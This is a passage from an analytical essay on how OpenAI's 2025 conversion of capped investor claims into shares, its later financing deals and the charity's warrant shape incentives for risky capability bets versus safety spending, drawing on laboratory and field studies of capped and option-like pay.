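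By October 2025 both threats were weaker than they looked. At the new valuation of $500 billion, an investor who took the refund would have given up a stake worth perhaps three times the refund. SoftBank would have passed up $10 billion of stock at about three-fifths of the market price. The blogger thezvi makes this argument about the refunds, and adds that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on the old ones. But the buyers who paid $500 billion probably expected the caps to go, and might have paid less otherwise. Microsoft, which could block a change of structure, would also have wanted something in return for letting new investors have better terms than its own.

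### What Delaware and California required

OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general who supervise charities in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Its original plan would have ended the charity's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan in 2025 after both offices pressed it to do so.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. The charity alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the charity's board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not on the company's,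 and at least one more director had to do the same within a year.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains similar terms. It also requires the charity to give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a sale of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. Only the charity's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

### The charity's payoff before and after

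The table compares what the charity would receive under the old and new terms, in billions of dollars. It assumes the company pays out its whole value on a single date, without taxes. The old ceiling is $275 billion if no target has grown, $330 billion if every target has grown by 20 per cent once, as may have happened by October 2025, and $821 billion after six increases, the last of which would have happened by late 2030. These figures leave out the inflation adjustment and any capped investors who joined after the 2023 agreement. Below the ceiling, the charity gets 2.2 per cent, its proportion of all the targets. Under the new terms, the table assumes later share sales do not dilute the charity's 26 per cent. The warrant pays nothing because the company is never worth more than ten times $500 billion in the table.

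| Company's value | Old terms, ceiling 275 | Old terms, ceiling 330 | Old terms, ceiling 821 | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 65 |
| 500 | 231 | 177 | 11 | 130 |
| 2,000 | 1,731 | 1,677 | 1,197 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 4,677 | 4,197 | 1,300 |

The charity does better with shares if the company is worth less than $363 billion, $436 billion or $1,085 billion, depending on the ceiling on investor payoffs. Above that value it does worse, by a further 74 cents for each extra dollar, because it now receives 26 cents of each dollar above the ceiling instead of all of it.

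If OpenAI was worth $500 billion and the payout ceiling was $330 billion, the exchange cost the charity $47 billion. Microsoft gained about $25 billion of that, and staff and other investors gained the rest. With a ceiling of $275 billion, the charity lost $101 billion and Microsoft gained $43 billion. These losses are calculated as if OpenAI paid out immediately, which the charity had no power to order.

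### Pricing the warrant

The warrant is a call option that expires after 15 years. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the charity receives more equity the further the share price ends above that level. The share price would have to rise 16.6 per cent a year to increase tenfold in 15 years. OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the exact formula.

The Black–Scholes formula can still price an option on a single share. If the share is worth 1 today, the strike is 10, the term is 15 years and the interest rate is 4 per cent, the strike has a present value of 5.49. At 60 per cent volatility, d₁ is 0.43 and d₂ is −1.89, so the option is worth 0.666 − 5.49 × 0.029, or 0.51 of a share. It is worth 0.21 at 40 per cent volatility and 0.74 at 80 per cent.

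In the model, at 60 per cent volatility, the share price rises more than tenfold in only about 3 per cent of cases. In those cases it averages about 42 times its starting level, which would make OpenAI worth some $21 trillion even if it issued no more shares. Anyone who doubts that OpenAI could become so valuable would value the warrant at well below half a share.

The $26.8 billion that the charity reported for its share rights at the end of 2025 comes from a tax filing that The New York Times described on 1 December 2026. The filing valued the charity's equity at $140.2 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the article at length, uses only the word "rights", but a Chinese account of the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), calls them warrants.

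If the $26.8 billion is the value of the warrant, the formula gives the number of shares it covers. A 26 per cent equity stake worth $140.2 billion implies a company worth about $539 billion.

| Volatility | Value of one option, in shares | Shares covered, as a percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.21 | 24% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 7% |

The result assumes that whoever prepared the filing used a formula like this one. If they discounted the warrant because the charity cannot easily sell it, they would have needed more shares to reach the same total.

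The warrant also closely resembles the charity's old residual. It expires in late 2040 and pays out only if the company is worth more than $5 trillion, assuming no new shares. If every target had kept growing by 20 per cent a year, the ceiling would have reached $5.1 trillion by then. So if OpenAI had paid nobody in the meantime, the old residual would have been a similar option, but on the whole company instead of a fraction of it.

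On these assumptions, and with the company valued at $500 billion, the charity's old residual was worth about $101 billion at 40 per cent volatility, $252 billion at 60 per cent and $371 billion at 80 per cent. Its 26 per cent stake plus its warrant, which the filing implies was worth 5 per cent of the company, comes to about $155 billion. The charity therefore gained from the exchange only if volatility was below roughly 47 per cent. If only Microsoft's $60 billion target grew, the ceiling in 2040 would have been about $1.3 trillion, and the old residual would have been worth about $239 billion even at 40 per cent volatility.

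### The charge of underpayment

Thezvi estimates that the exchange took more than $250 billion from the charity and thinks more than $500 billion is plausible. He also quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which describes the exchange as humanity giving up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to.

OpenAI replies that the charity's board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), stresses in *Built to benefit everyone* that the charity now has a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a reasonable point, because the old contracts set no date for any payment. According to the tax filing, the charity had only about $14 million at the start of 2025. OpenAI also expects the stake and the warrant together to make the charity the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success.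 That may be true, but the charity would have gained much more under the old terms if the company had become worth trillions.

With an immediate payout and a ceiling of $275 billion, the charity's loss exceeds $250 billion once the company is worth about $700 billion. By February 2026, four months after the exchange, investors were buying in at a valuation of $730 billion. At that value, the charity would have lost $271 billion with a ceiling of $275 billion, $217 billion with a ceiling of $330 billion, and about $153 billion if every target had been increased twice by then. Thezvi's lower figure is therefore possible, but only under the assumptions that favour the charity. Some of the rise in value may also have come from money that OpenAI could not have raised with the caps in place.

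Critics also object to how the parties set the price. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), writing for a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, say in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity received fair value, and that a court or regulator could still order the company to hand over more shares. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyse the exchange, but the state's announcement does not value the old claim. California relied on OpenAI's statement that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the charity when it agreed not to object. California's attorney general has since told the coalition that an investigation of OpenAI is under way, but did not say that it concerns the price.

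Thezvi thinks the charity's control rights, if they last, matter more than its share of the profits, and he considers the new control rights about as good as anyone could have hoped for. He worries that they will not last, because a party that has given up its financial rights may find it harder to keep its right to decide.

### Who steers now

Before the exchange, the investors had a concave payoff and the charity had a convex one. Apart from the warrant, both now gain or lose in proportion to the company's value. The earlier example of a company that could carry on, make a capability bet or pay for a safety programme shows how this changes their preferences. In that example, any failure did $400 million of harm to outsiders.

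With a cap of 100, the investors preferred the safety programme, which paid them 95 on average, to the bet, which paid them 50. With 74 per cent of the ordinary shares, they expect 204 from the programme and 222 from the bet, so they now prefer the bet unless they care enough about the harm.

The conversion has the opposite effect on the charity. It used to expect 69.5 more from the bet than from the programme, but with 26 per cent of the shares it expects only 6.4 more. It would now choose the programme if a dollar of harm to others mattered to it as much as losing 4 cents of its own money, down from 39 cents before the conversion.

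The change should therefore make OpenAI more careful if the charity's directors make the decisions, and less careful if investors or managers with uncapped shares make them. This holds for a company near or above its old ceiling, as OpenAI was in October 2025, but not for one far below it, as OpenAI was in early 2023.

The charity formally controls the company, but all its directors except Kolter also joined the company's board at the time of the exchange, so nearly the same people run both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who calls the charity's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring closely, says that only the charity can appoint the company's directors, but others can also dismiss them.

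The rule that directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions is probably the strongest protection against a payoff that favours risk. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define which decisions those are. The rule clearly covers stopping the release of a dangerous model, but it might not cover giving most of the year's computing power to a larger training run instead of safety research. Most of the capability bets in these examples are choices of the second kind.

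The warrant makes the charity's payoff slightly convex again. If the warrant covers 10 per cent of the company, the charity gains about 36 cents instead of 26 for each extra dollar of company value above the strike. Only the price at expiry counts, so the warrant gives the charity no reason to want a quick rise. But it could make a gamble attractive shortly before 2040 if the price were a little below the strike.

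### Caps that investors expect to lose

A cap can affect an investor's choices only if the investor believes it will still apply when the company pays out. Suppose the investors in the three-project company think it may replace their cap of 100 with 74 per cent of the shares, and that this is equally likely after any success. They prefer the safety programme unless they put the chance of replacement above 71 per cent.

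But a company is more likely to drop a cap when a lot of money lies above it. Suppose the company would do so only after a successful capability bet, when it was worth 600. Investors would then prefer the bet if they saw just a 26 per cent chance that the cap would be dropped. Removing caps only after a great success rewards the investors who pushed for the bet.

OpenAI's history follows this pattern fairly closely. It let the caps grow in 2023 and removed them in 2025, after its value had passed the old ceiling. Investors who bought in October 2024 had a right to a refund if the company did not change its structure, so their caps are very unlikely to have made them cautious. It is unknown whether the 2019 investors expected a similar change, but their caps were too high to matter at the time. Investors in the next company to announce a cap will know that OpenAI removed its caps, and may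 expect the same to happen again.

### Conversion rights agreed in advance

Investors can get some of the gains from great success without renegotiating their contract. *Investment Incentives, Debt, and Warrants* (Green, 1984) showed that a right to convert debt into shares can remove the owner's reason to gamble with a lender's money, because the lender can claim part of any large gain, which makes the gamble worth less to the owner.

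In the earlier example, a company's owner owed a lender 100. After any repayment, the owner expected 200 from a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of returning 500, but 180 from a plan with a 90 per cent chance of returning 300.

Now the lender may exchange the debt for 30 per cent of the company. If the plan succeeds, that share is worth 90, so the lender prefers repayment of its 100 and the owner still gets 200. If the gamble succeeds, the lender converts and takes 150, which leaves the owner with 350 instead of 400. The owner expects 180 from the plan and 175 from the gamble, and so chooses the plan. The lender doesn't convert under the plan, so the right costs the owner nothing.

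OpenAI's capped investors had no agreed right to convert. If they had, the charity's payoff above the ceiling would have been less steep, and everyone would have known the terms before the company became valuable. Instead, the 2025 exchange gave the investors shares all at once, at a price they had to bargain over. But it removed the worst of the charity's financial incentives. In the three-project example, the charity now gains from a capability bet only if the chance of success is above 46 per cent, the same threshold as for a sole owner. Before the exchange, the charity's threshold was 37 per cent.

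Green's remedy leads owners to choose the project that makes the firm most valuable, but it does nothing about harm to outsiders. Under Green's contract, owners find a bet that raises the company's value and endangers everyone else as attractive as a sole owner would.

### New preferred stock and money tied to milestones

For about four months, OpenAI's shareholders all held the same type of stock. In February 2026 the company raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. GeekWire reported that Amazon had committed $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each. Amazon bought Series C preferred stock. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) refers to a price at which holders convert this stock into ordinary shares, with protection against dilution from later share sales.

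The new stock partly brings back the layers. Preferred stock normally carries a liquidation preference, as in nearly all the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied. Suppose the preference equals the $110 billion that the new investors paid, the charity owned 26 per cent before the round and the company then sells for $400 billion. The new investors are paid first, and the charity gets about $75 billion, compared with about $90 billion if everyone had held ordinary shares. The preference protects the investors who paid the highest price, but it gives the charity and the staff a reason to gamble if the company's value falls close to the preferred sum. Recent valuations are far above that level. As Green described, the right to convert lets the preferred holders share in any large gain.

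Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI at the start. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it could buy the other $35 billion of stock at any time, at about $688 a share, and had to buy it once OpenAI reached specified milestones or listed its shares. The agreement was to lapse at the end of 2028. Its published version omits the milestones, but The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relays a report by The Information that one was the achievement of AGI.

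Amazon's right to buy was a call option, most valuable if OpenAI prospered. If OpenAI did badly, few others would pay $688 a share, so its right to make Amazon buy would be most valuable then. OpenAI would therefore have had the strongest reason to rush towards the milestone when it was struggling. If the milestone was a level of capability, the contract would have encouraged OpenAI to gamble on reaching it when failure would have hurt the company most.

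That situation never arose. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid in full by the start of August, although OpenAI had not gone public, and that Amazon did not say which milestones released the money. Amazon may simply have chosen to buy. By September OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, so the February price was a bargain.

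Venture capital investors have long tied money to results, but the sums are now much larger. Safety testing that delays a milestone by three months might hold up $35 billion, which would pay for a very large share of a year's computing. The delay would hold up the money even if the investor paid a fair price for the stock and the company lost no value.

### Microsoft's capped share of revenue

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft was to keep its 20 per cent share of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Verification would have ended a large expense for OpenAI, which added to the reward for a successful bet on AI capabilities. Microsoft would have lost that income, but it had secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI.

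In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying their revenue-sharing payments to AGI. According to OpenAI (2026), it will pay Microsoft the same percentage through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026) gives this cap as $38 billion, citing The Information.

At a 20 per cent revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. EconoTimes reported that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, and at that pace it would take just under four years. The claim now resembles a loan that OpenAI repays out of sales. Microsoft wants the company to survive and sell enough to reach the cap, but it gains nothing from this claim on sales beyond it. The amendment probably reduces OpenAI's appetite for risk a little, since a breakthrough no longer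 ends the payments. Microsoft's shares, worth about $135 billion at the time of the exchange, still matter much more to it than the remaining revenue share.

### Guaranteed returns for private equity

In May 2026 OpenAI set up a consulting business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with $4 billion from private equity firms and other investors. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that the investors are guaranteed a return of at least 17.5 per cent and that their profits are capped, while OpenAI keeps majority control. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) gave the guaranteed return as 17.5 per cent a year over five years. OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the guarantee nor the cap, and TPG, the lead investor, declined to comment on reports of guaranteed returns, according to Private Equity Wire.

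These investors are guaranteed a minimum return as well as being subject to a cap, whereas OpenAI's earlier capped investors could lose everything. If both limits are firm and OpenAI can honour the guarantee, the new investors care little about how well the consulting business does. OpenAI bears the losses below the minimum and keeps the gains above the cap. Unless the guarantee fails, it therefore cannot shift the cost of a failed project in this business to its investors, as the owner of an indebted firm can shift it to lenders.

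The guarantee is a fixed cost to the rest of OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* estimates that it could cost up to $700 million a year, compared with a projected loss of about $14 billion in 2026. If the return compounds, OpenAI would owe the investors nearly $9 billion after five years. The guarantee is too small to change the company's attitude to risk by itself, but it ranks ahead of the charity's shares and is due whether or not OpenAI succeeds.

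### Computing bills that work like debt

OpenAI's promises to buy computing power are far larger. GeekWire reported that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon, on top of its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft. These commitments total $388 billion, or nearly eight years of revenue at the November 2026 rate.

A supplier with such a contract has a claim that ranks ahead of the shareholders' and does not grow with the company's success. If revenue fell far short of the bills, the contract would create the same risk-shifting problem as a loan. It is less binding than a loan, because a supplier that stops providing the service also saves the cost of providing it, and the parties can renegotiate.

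Microsoft and Amazon are also shareholders, which weakens the conflict. A supplier that both is owed money and owns shares loses on the debt when a gamble fails and gains on the shares when it succeeds. This is close to the position of Green's lender, who has the right to convert debt into shares. It gives the two suppliers more reason to accept risk than a pure creditor has, but less than an investor who owns only shares. Computing contracts also push OpenAI to use the capacity it has bought, because a pause in training or releases leaves it paying for machines that earn nothing.

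### The planned listing

Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying OpenAI wanted to put safety and alignment first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now puts the listing in the first half of 2027. OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September target of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

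A listing usually turns preferred stock into ordinary shares, so it would probably remove the new investors' protection against losses and make everyone's payoff proportional to the company's value again. Staff could sell their shares more easily, and a researcher who has moved most of that wealth into other investments has less personal reason to avoid a bet that might ruin the company. New public shareholders would own uncapped shares but would have no say in appointing directors unless they bought Class N stock.

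The listing would also make it easier for the charity to sell its shares. The charity has promised $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks, but gave only about $41 million in grants in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion of grants, according to 凤凰网. It has few ways to raise the rest unless it sells shares or the company pays dividends, so for now its grants depend on a high share price.

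Aguilar and Bracy note that the charity could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and still control the board, because its Class N stock is separate from its ordinary shares. They present this as a risk for other investors, who would be subject to a controlling holder with no money at stake. It could be an advantage for safety, because in the three-project example a charity that had sold its shares would lose no money by choosing the safety programme.

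## Laboratory and field experiments on capped and option-like pay

OpenAI changed its investors' claims, its cloud contract and its safety rules at the same time, so its history cannot show how the shape of a payoff alone affects risk-taking. Experiments can isolate that effect because researchers assign the payment rules at random. In real companies, cautious people may choose capped contracts and bold people may choose options, which makes it hard to tell whether the contract or the person explains the risk-taking.

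### A capped bonus and a conditional one

The most direct test of a cap is *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018). The four researchers, three of whom worked at the Bank of England, tested whether rules on bankers' bonuses make people more careful.

The 173 participants, whose average age was 26, played investment managers at a fictional bank. Each chose one of six assets from a list that gave the odds and returns. One group received a bonus of about £1 for every £1 million the asset earned and nothing if it lost money. A second group had the same bonus, capped at £4. A third group had a malus, a rule that cancels an unpaid bonus if things go wrong. They kept their bonus only if the investment also avoided a loss the following year. The experiment did not include clawback, which recovers a bonus after payment.

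Participants first chose an asset for an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. Those with the proportional bonus took more risk for the bank than with the inheritance. Harris and colleagues found that the capped and malus groups chose high-risk assets less often than the proportional group. This matches the models' prediction for a cap within reach, because the £4 limit removed the extra reward for a very large gain. The researchers used only one cap, so they did not test whether a much higher one would have an effect.

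In a later task, participants received a bonus only if the asset earned £5 million. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The average variance of the chosen assets rose by about 8.5, on a scale from 0 for a sure return to about 28 for the riskiest asset. The payment rules explain most of this, because a safe asset that cannot earn £5 million pays participants nothing. A capped participant gets £4 for reaching the target and nothing for missing it, so the best choice is the asset most likely to reach it, even if that asset is risky.

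The same thing would happen in the earlier example of a company with three projects if its investors, with their cap of 100, received nothing unless the company was worth at least 500. They would choose the capability bet, because neither carrying on nor the safety programme could raise the company to that value. Milestones like those in Amazon's agreement with OpenAI can therefore undo the caution that a cap would otherwise produce.

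Harris, Tanaka and Soane repeated part of the test with 253 participants. The cap and the malus again reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a person's own results. Participants took more risk when the bonus depended on beating others, and both restrictions then had much less effect. They took less risk when the bonus required their team to avoid a loss.

The cap may also have discouraged effort. In one task of the first experiment, participants could reveal up to 24 more assets, one for each five-digit sum they got right. The proportional group attempted 11.5 sums on average, the malus group 10.3 and the capped group 8.8. Eleven people in the capped group (19.3 per cent) attempted none, compared with five (8.8 per cent) in the proportional group. That gap could be due to chance, and Harris and colleagues call it only "some evidence". But it makes sense that people search less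 for a better asset when their bonus stops at £4. Capped staff at an AI developer might also search less hard for better projects, including safer ones.

Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023) point out in *Does the bonus cap work?* that the laboratory cap limited total pay, whereas the European rule limits a banker's bonus relative to salary. The experiment is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's capped units than to the banking rule that prompted it.

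### Option-like pay and asset prices

In *Do option-like incentives induce overvaluation?*, Holmen, Kirchler and Kleinlercher (2014) tested the opposite of capped pay, which is pay that rises with gains but does not fall with losses. They put 180 students in Gothenburg and Innsbruck into 18 markets of ten. Each trader began with 40 units of an asset and 2,000 Taler, a play currency. At the end, each unit paid 15 Taler with 80 per cent probability and 65 with 20 per cent, so it was worth 25 on average.

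In six markets, traders received linear pay of one euro for every 200 Taler of final wealth. In another six they received €8 plus about €2.19 for every 100 Taler above 3,000, which works like a call option. In the last six, half the traders had each kind of pay. Someone who never traded would earn €15 on average under either scheme, but would receive €13 or €23 with linear pay and €8 or €43 with option-like pay.

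A trader who cares only about average earnings does better to buy than to sell when the price is below a break-even level. That level is 25 with linear pay. With option-like pay it is about 39.5, if the trader can buy or sell everything at one price, because the trader is guaranteed €8 even if the asset pays only 15.

| Traders' pay | Break-even price | Median market price | Median overvaluation |
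|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 | 24.96 | −0.2% |
| Option-like | 39.5 | 37.73 | 50.9% |
| Half of each | n/a | 31.37 | 25.5% |

The prices are very close to the break-even points. Holmen and colleagues also conclude that traders with option-like pay acted rationally in buying at inflated prices. There were only six markets of each kind, and one with linear pay was overvalued by 51.5 per cent, but the difference between linear and option-like pay is statistically significant. The mixed markets did not differ significantly from the linear ones.

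In the mixed markets, traders with option-like pay held about 51 units of the asset towards the end, compared with 28 for the others. The gap between their wealth in the good and bad outcomes was more than 80 per cent wider than the other traders' gap. A test before trading found no difference in the two groups' attitudes to risk. This estimate is less certain than the price result because it comes from only 60 traders and is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

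*The impact of different incentive schemes on asset prices* (Kleinlercher, Huber and Kirchler, 2014) compared a bonus, a capped bonus, linear pay and a penalty. Prices for an asset with the same expected payout differed by more than 100 per cent between schemes, and were highest under bonuses and lowest under penalties. In markets that mixed schemes, traders with bonuses preferred the riskier asset and those facing penalties mostly held cash. A penalty for losses without a matching reward for gains has roughly the shape of a capped claim close to its cap, so the caution of traders facing penalties supports the model.

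### When someone else receives the excess

At OpenAI, the money above the caps went to the charity. Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot (2016), in *Compensation schemes, liquidity provision, and asset prices*, tested a similar arrangement in 20 sessions in Frankfurt. Half the participants were investors with 2,000 Taler each. The others were traders, who each had a fixed wage of 2,000 and traded an asset with one investor's money over 15 periods. Investors could add or withdraw money in every period.

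The researchers varied whether traders shared losses with their investor. They also varied whether the traders' half of the gains was capped at 300, with the investor receiving the rest.

| Trader's terms | Trader / investor after a gain of 1,000 | Trader / investor after a loss of 1,000 | Asset prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares losses, no cap | 2,500 / 2,500 | 1,500 / 1,500 | Close to average value |
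| Shares losses, capped | 2,300 / 2,700 | 1,500 / 1,500 | Close to average value |
| No losses, no cap | 2,500 / 2,500 | 2,000 / 1,000 | Far above average value |
| No losses, capped | 2,300 / 2,700 | 2,000 / 1,000 | Far above average value |

Traders who did not share losses pushed prices towards the most the asset could pay. In six of their ten sessions, prices were near or above that maximum even in the last period. The cap made no clear difference, but with five sessions for each set of terms, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

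An even chance of gaining or losing 1,000 shows why the cap had so little effect. A trader who shares no losses gains 250 on average from the gamble without a cap and 150 with one, so the gamble is attractive either way. A trader who shares losses breaks even on average without a cap and loses 100 with one. The cap therefore makes a trader refuse the gamble only if the trader also shares losses.

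The Bank of England's participants shared no losses either, yet a cap made them more careful. They were choosing between assets with different odds, and the cap removed the main reason to accept worse odds for a bigger gain. The Frankfurt traders, by contrast, were deciding how much to pay for a single asset. In Baghestanian and colleagues' model, a trader who has reached the cap and cannot lose anything does not care what price they pay.

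When there was no cap, the investors in Frankfurt gave traders who did not share losses about 72 Taler more per period than they gave traders who did. The lenders in Jensen and Meckling's model expect the gamble and pay less for the owner's promise, so by the same reasoning the investors should have given these traders less. The investors also added money after prices had risen. If investors in AI developers behave like this, the price of capital will do little to discourage excessive risk.

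The researchers measured how much each participant cared about other people's earnings and found no link between a session's average score and the size of its price bubble. The results show no sign that concern for the person bearing the losses restrained the traders, though twenty sessions are too few to rule out a link.

Making people share losses does not always make them cautious. In *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, Hartmann and Slapničar (2014) gave 153 students an investment task over two periods. The students took more risk under a scheme with a wide range of bonuses, including negative ones. The wider range may have tempted them more than the possible losses deterred them. Deferring the bonus did not affect risk-taking at first, but it changed how students responded in the second period to their earlier gains and losses.

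### Loan officers and the wish to win

Most of these participants were students or of student age, but *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) studied loan officers at commercial banks in India. Officers whose pay depended strongly on their results examined loan applications more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. The improvement was smaller when the researchers deferred the pay or limited the officers' liability for losses.

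Strong financial incentives can therefore improve judgement as well as encourage gambling. Staff with a large stake in an AI developer may test a system more carefully if they expect a failure to cost them money soon. But if the harm appears only after they have sold their shares, their stake gives them much less reason to look for it. Deferring their pay would keep them exposed to losses for longer, but the loan officers' response suggests that it could make them work less hard.

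Professionals also take risks for reasons other than money. For *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing worse than others took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if it did not affect their pay. Students took more risk only when a high rank earned them money. In Kirchler and colleagues' 2016 draft, which covered 204 professionals, attaching money to the ranking did not increase their risk-taking further.

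These rankings were anonymous, so the professionals could not have been trying to impress anyone. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues then tested the effect of publicly announcing winners or losers, with 330 professionals and 864 students, in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (2019). The announcements had little effect on the professionals' risk-taking, because those who were behind took more risk even without them.

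Capping what a winner can earn does not reduce the wish to win. Public benchmarks rank AI models constantly, and a developer that falls behind might make a risky bet on capabilities even if every investor and employee had a capped claim. The effect of competition on risk-taking may also depend on how much rivals know about one another. Brown, Ryvkin and Brookins (2017), in *Peer information and risk taking under competitive and non-competitive pay schemes*, found that paying people by relative performance reduced risk-taking when they knew nothing about their peers, but increased it when they could see their peers' choices or results. AI developers can see their rivals' released models, so they are probably closer to the second case.

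### Small stakes and known odds

The sums in these experiments were small. Participants in the first Bank of England experiment took home about £19 on average, including £10 for turning up. The average was €15.60 in Holmen's markets and €20.25 in Frankfurt, where sessions lasted less than two hours. Few people worry much about losing a few pounds, so experiments with option-like pay may exaggerate how eagerly a founder would gamble with their whole fortune in one company.

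The Bank of England experiment also told participants the exact odds of failure, so it could not measure errors in estimating them. An AI developer has to estimate its own odds, and people who would profit from a capability bet may persuade themselves that it is safer than it is.

The payment rules also stayed fixed. A participant who reached the £4 cap could not ask for a higher one, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when they expect a cap to be lifted, as OpenAI's caps were.

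Losses in the Bank of England experiment fell on an imaginary bank, and losses in the Frankfurt experiment fell on people who had chosen to invest and could ask for their money back. Neither experiment let participants give up part of their own pay to protect a third party, a choice that safety spending often requires.

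## Caps on bankers' bonuses and executives' stock options

Outside the laboratory, staff with capped bonuses can ask for higher wages to compensate, and an employer who wants to keep them may agree. The European Union capped bankers' bonuses in 2014, and the United Kingdom lifted its version of the cap in 2023. In the United States, an accounting rule and the timing of pay plans changed how many stock options executives received. These changes affected managers' payoffs but barely changed the claims of shareholders and lenders.

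### The European limit

The European cap limits a banker's variable pay, which is mostly bonuses, to 100 per cent of fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders agree. It covers "material risk takers", including senior managers and traders whose decisions could change the risk of the whole bank. The rule does not limit total pay, so with shareholders' agreement a bank can still offer a bonus of €4 million if it pays a salary of €2 million.

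Suppose a banker has a salary of €1 million and a bonus of up to €4 million, and usually earns half the bonus, for a total of €3 million. The bank can comply with the 200 per cent limit by raising the salary to €1.5 million and cutting the maximum bonus to €3 million. The banker still expects €3 million, but now gets €1.5 million instead of €1 million in the worst year and €4.5 million instead of €5 million in the best year.

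The higher salary can make a cautious banker more willing to gamble. Suppose the banker can choose a safe strategy that earns half the maximum bonus for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of the whole bonus or none. Both give average total pay of €3 million, before and after the cap. If the banker's satisfaction rises with the square root of pay, the gamble was as good as a certain €2.62 million under the old contract and is as good as a certain €2.80 million under the new one. The cap reduces the prize for a big success, but the higher salary cushions a failure, so the gamble is now worth about €200,000 less to the banker than the safe strategy, instead of €380,000 less.

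*Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union*, written before the cap took effect, predicted that the cap would raise fixed pay and increase the incentive to take excessive risks. A financial industry association sponsored an earlier version of the paper, but the cap did raise fixed pay. Whether it also increased that incentive is much harder to settle.

### Directors' pay, departures and bank risk

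Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, studied the executive directors of large EU banks, using the remuneration reports of 45 banks in 14 countries for 2010 to 2016. In 2013, 24 directors at nine of the banks had contracts that allowed bonuses above the limit of 200 per cent of fixed pay, and their average maximum was about 430 per cent. The researchers compared these directors with those whose contracts already complied, and expected larger effects the further a contract was above the limit. Wagner's doctoral thesis, *How Labor Market Frictions Matter for Financial Decision Making* (2021), includes a draft of the study with fuller results.

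Nearly all the contracts complied soon after the cap took effect. The affected directors received roughly €0.5 million less in bonuses than the others, and their fixed pay rose. Their expected pay, estimated as fixed pay plus the maximum bonus times the share of it that directors typically earned, did not change significantly. However, the banks paid more of the total in shares and deferred more of it, which probably offset some of the insurance that higher salaries provided.

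Directors subject to the bonus cap left more often, but the increase came from chief executives of poorly performing banks. The most experienced and best-paid directors were no more likely to leave than before, although the industry had warned that talented managers would go. Colonnello and colleagues think boards became quicker to dismiss weak chief executives once they could no longer punish them as much by cutting their bonuses.

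The researchers found no fall in bank risk. In Wagner's draft, some measures of risk rose at the affected banks, including the cost of insuring against a bank's default and its beta, which measures how strongly its share price moves with the market. The researchers checked whether the banks had made more bad loans, taken on higher fixed costs or given their executives safer pay. Only safer pay was consistent with the rise in risk. In *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter compares this safer pay to insurance and argues that the bonus cap should be abolished.

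The evidence that the cap did not reduce risk is stronger than the evidence that it increased risk. Only nine banks had directors affected by the cap. These banks were large and paid high bonuses, so the European debt crisis and new capital rules may have affected them differently from other banks. The researchers adjusted for events in each country and year but still call their evidence suggestive.

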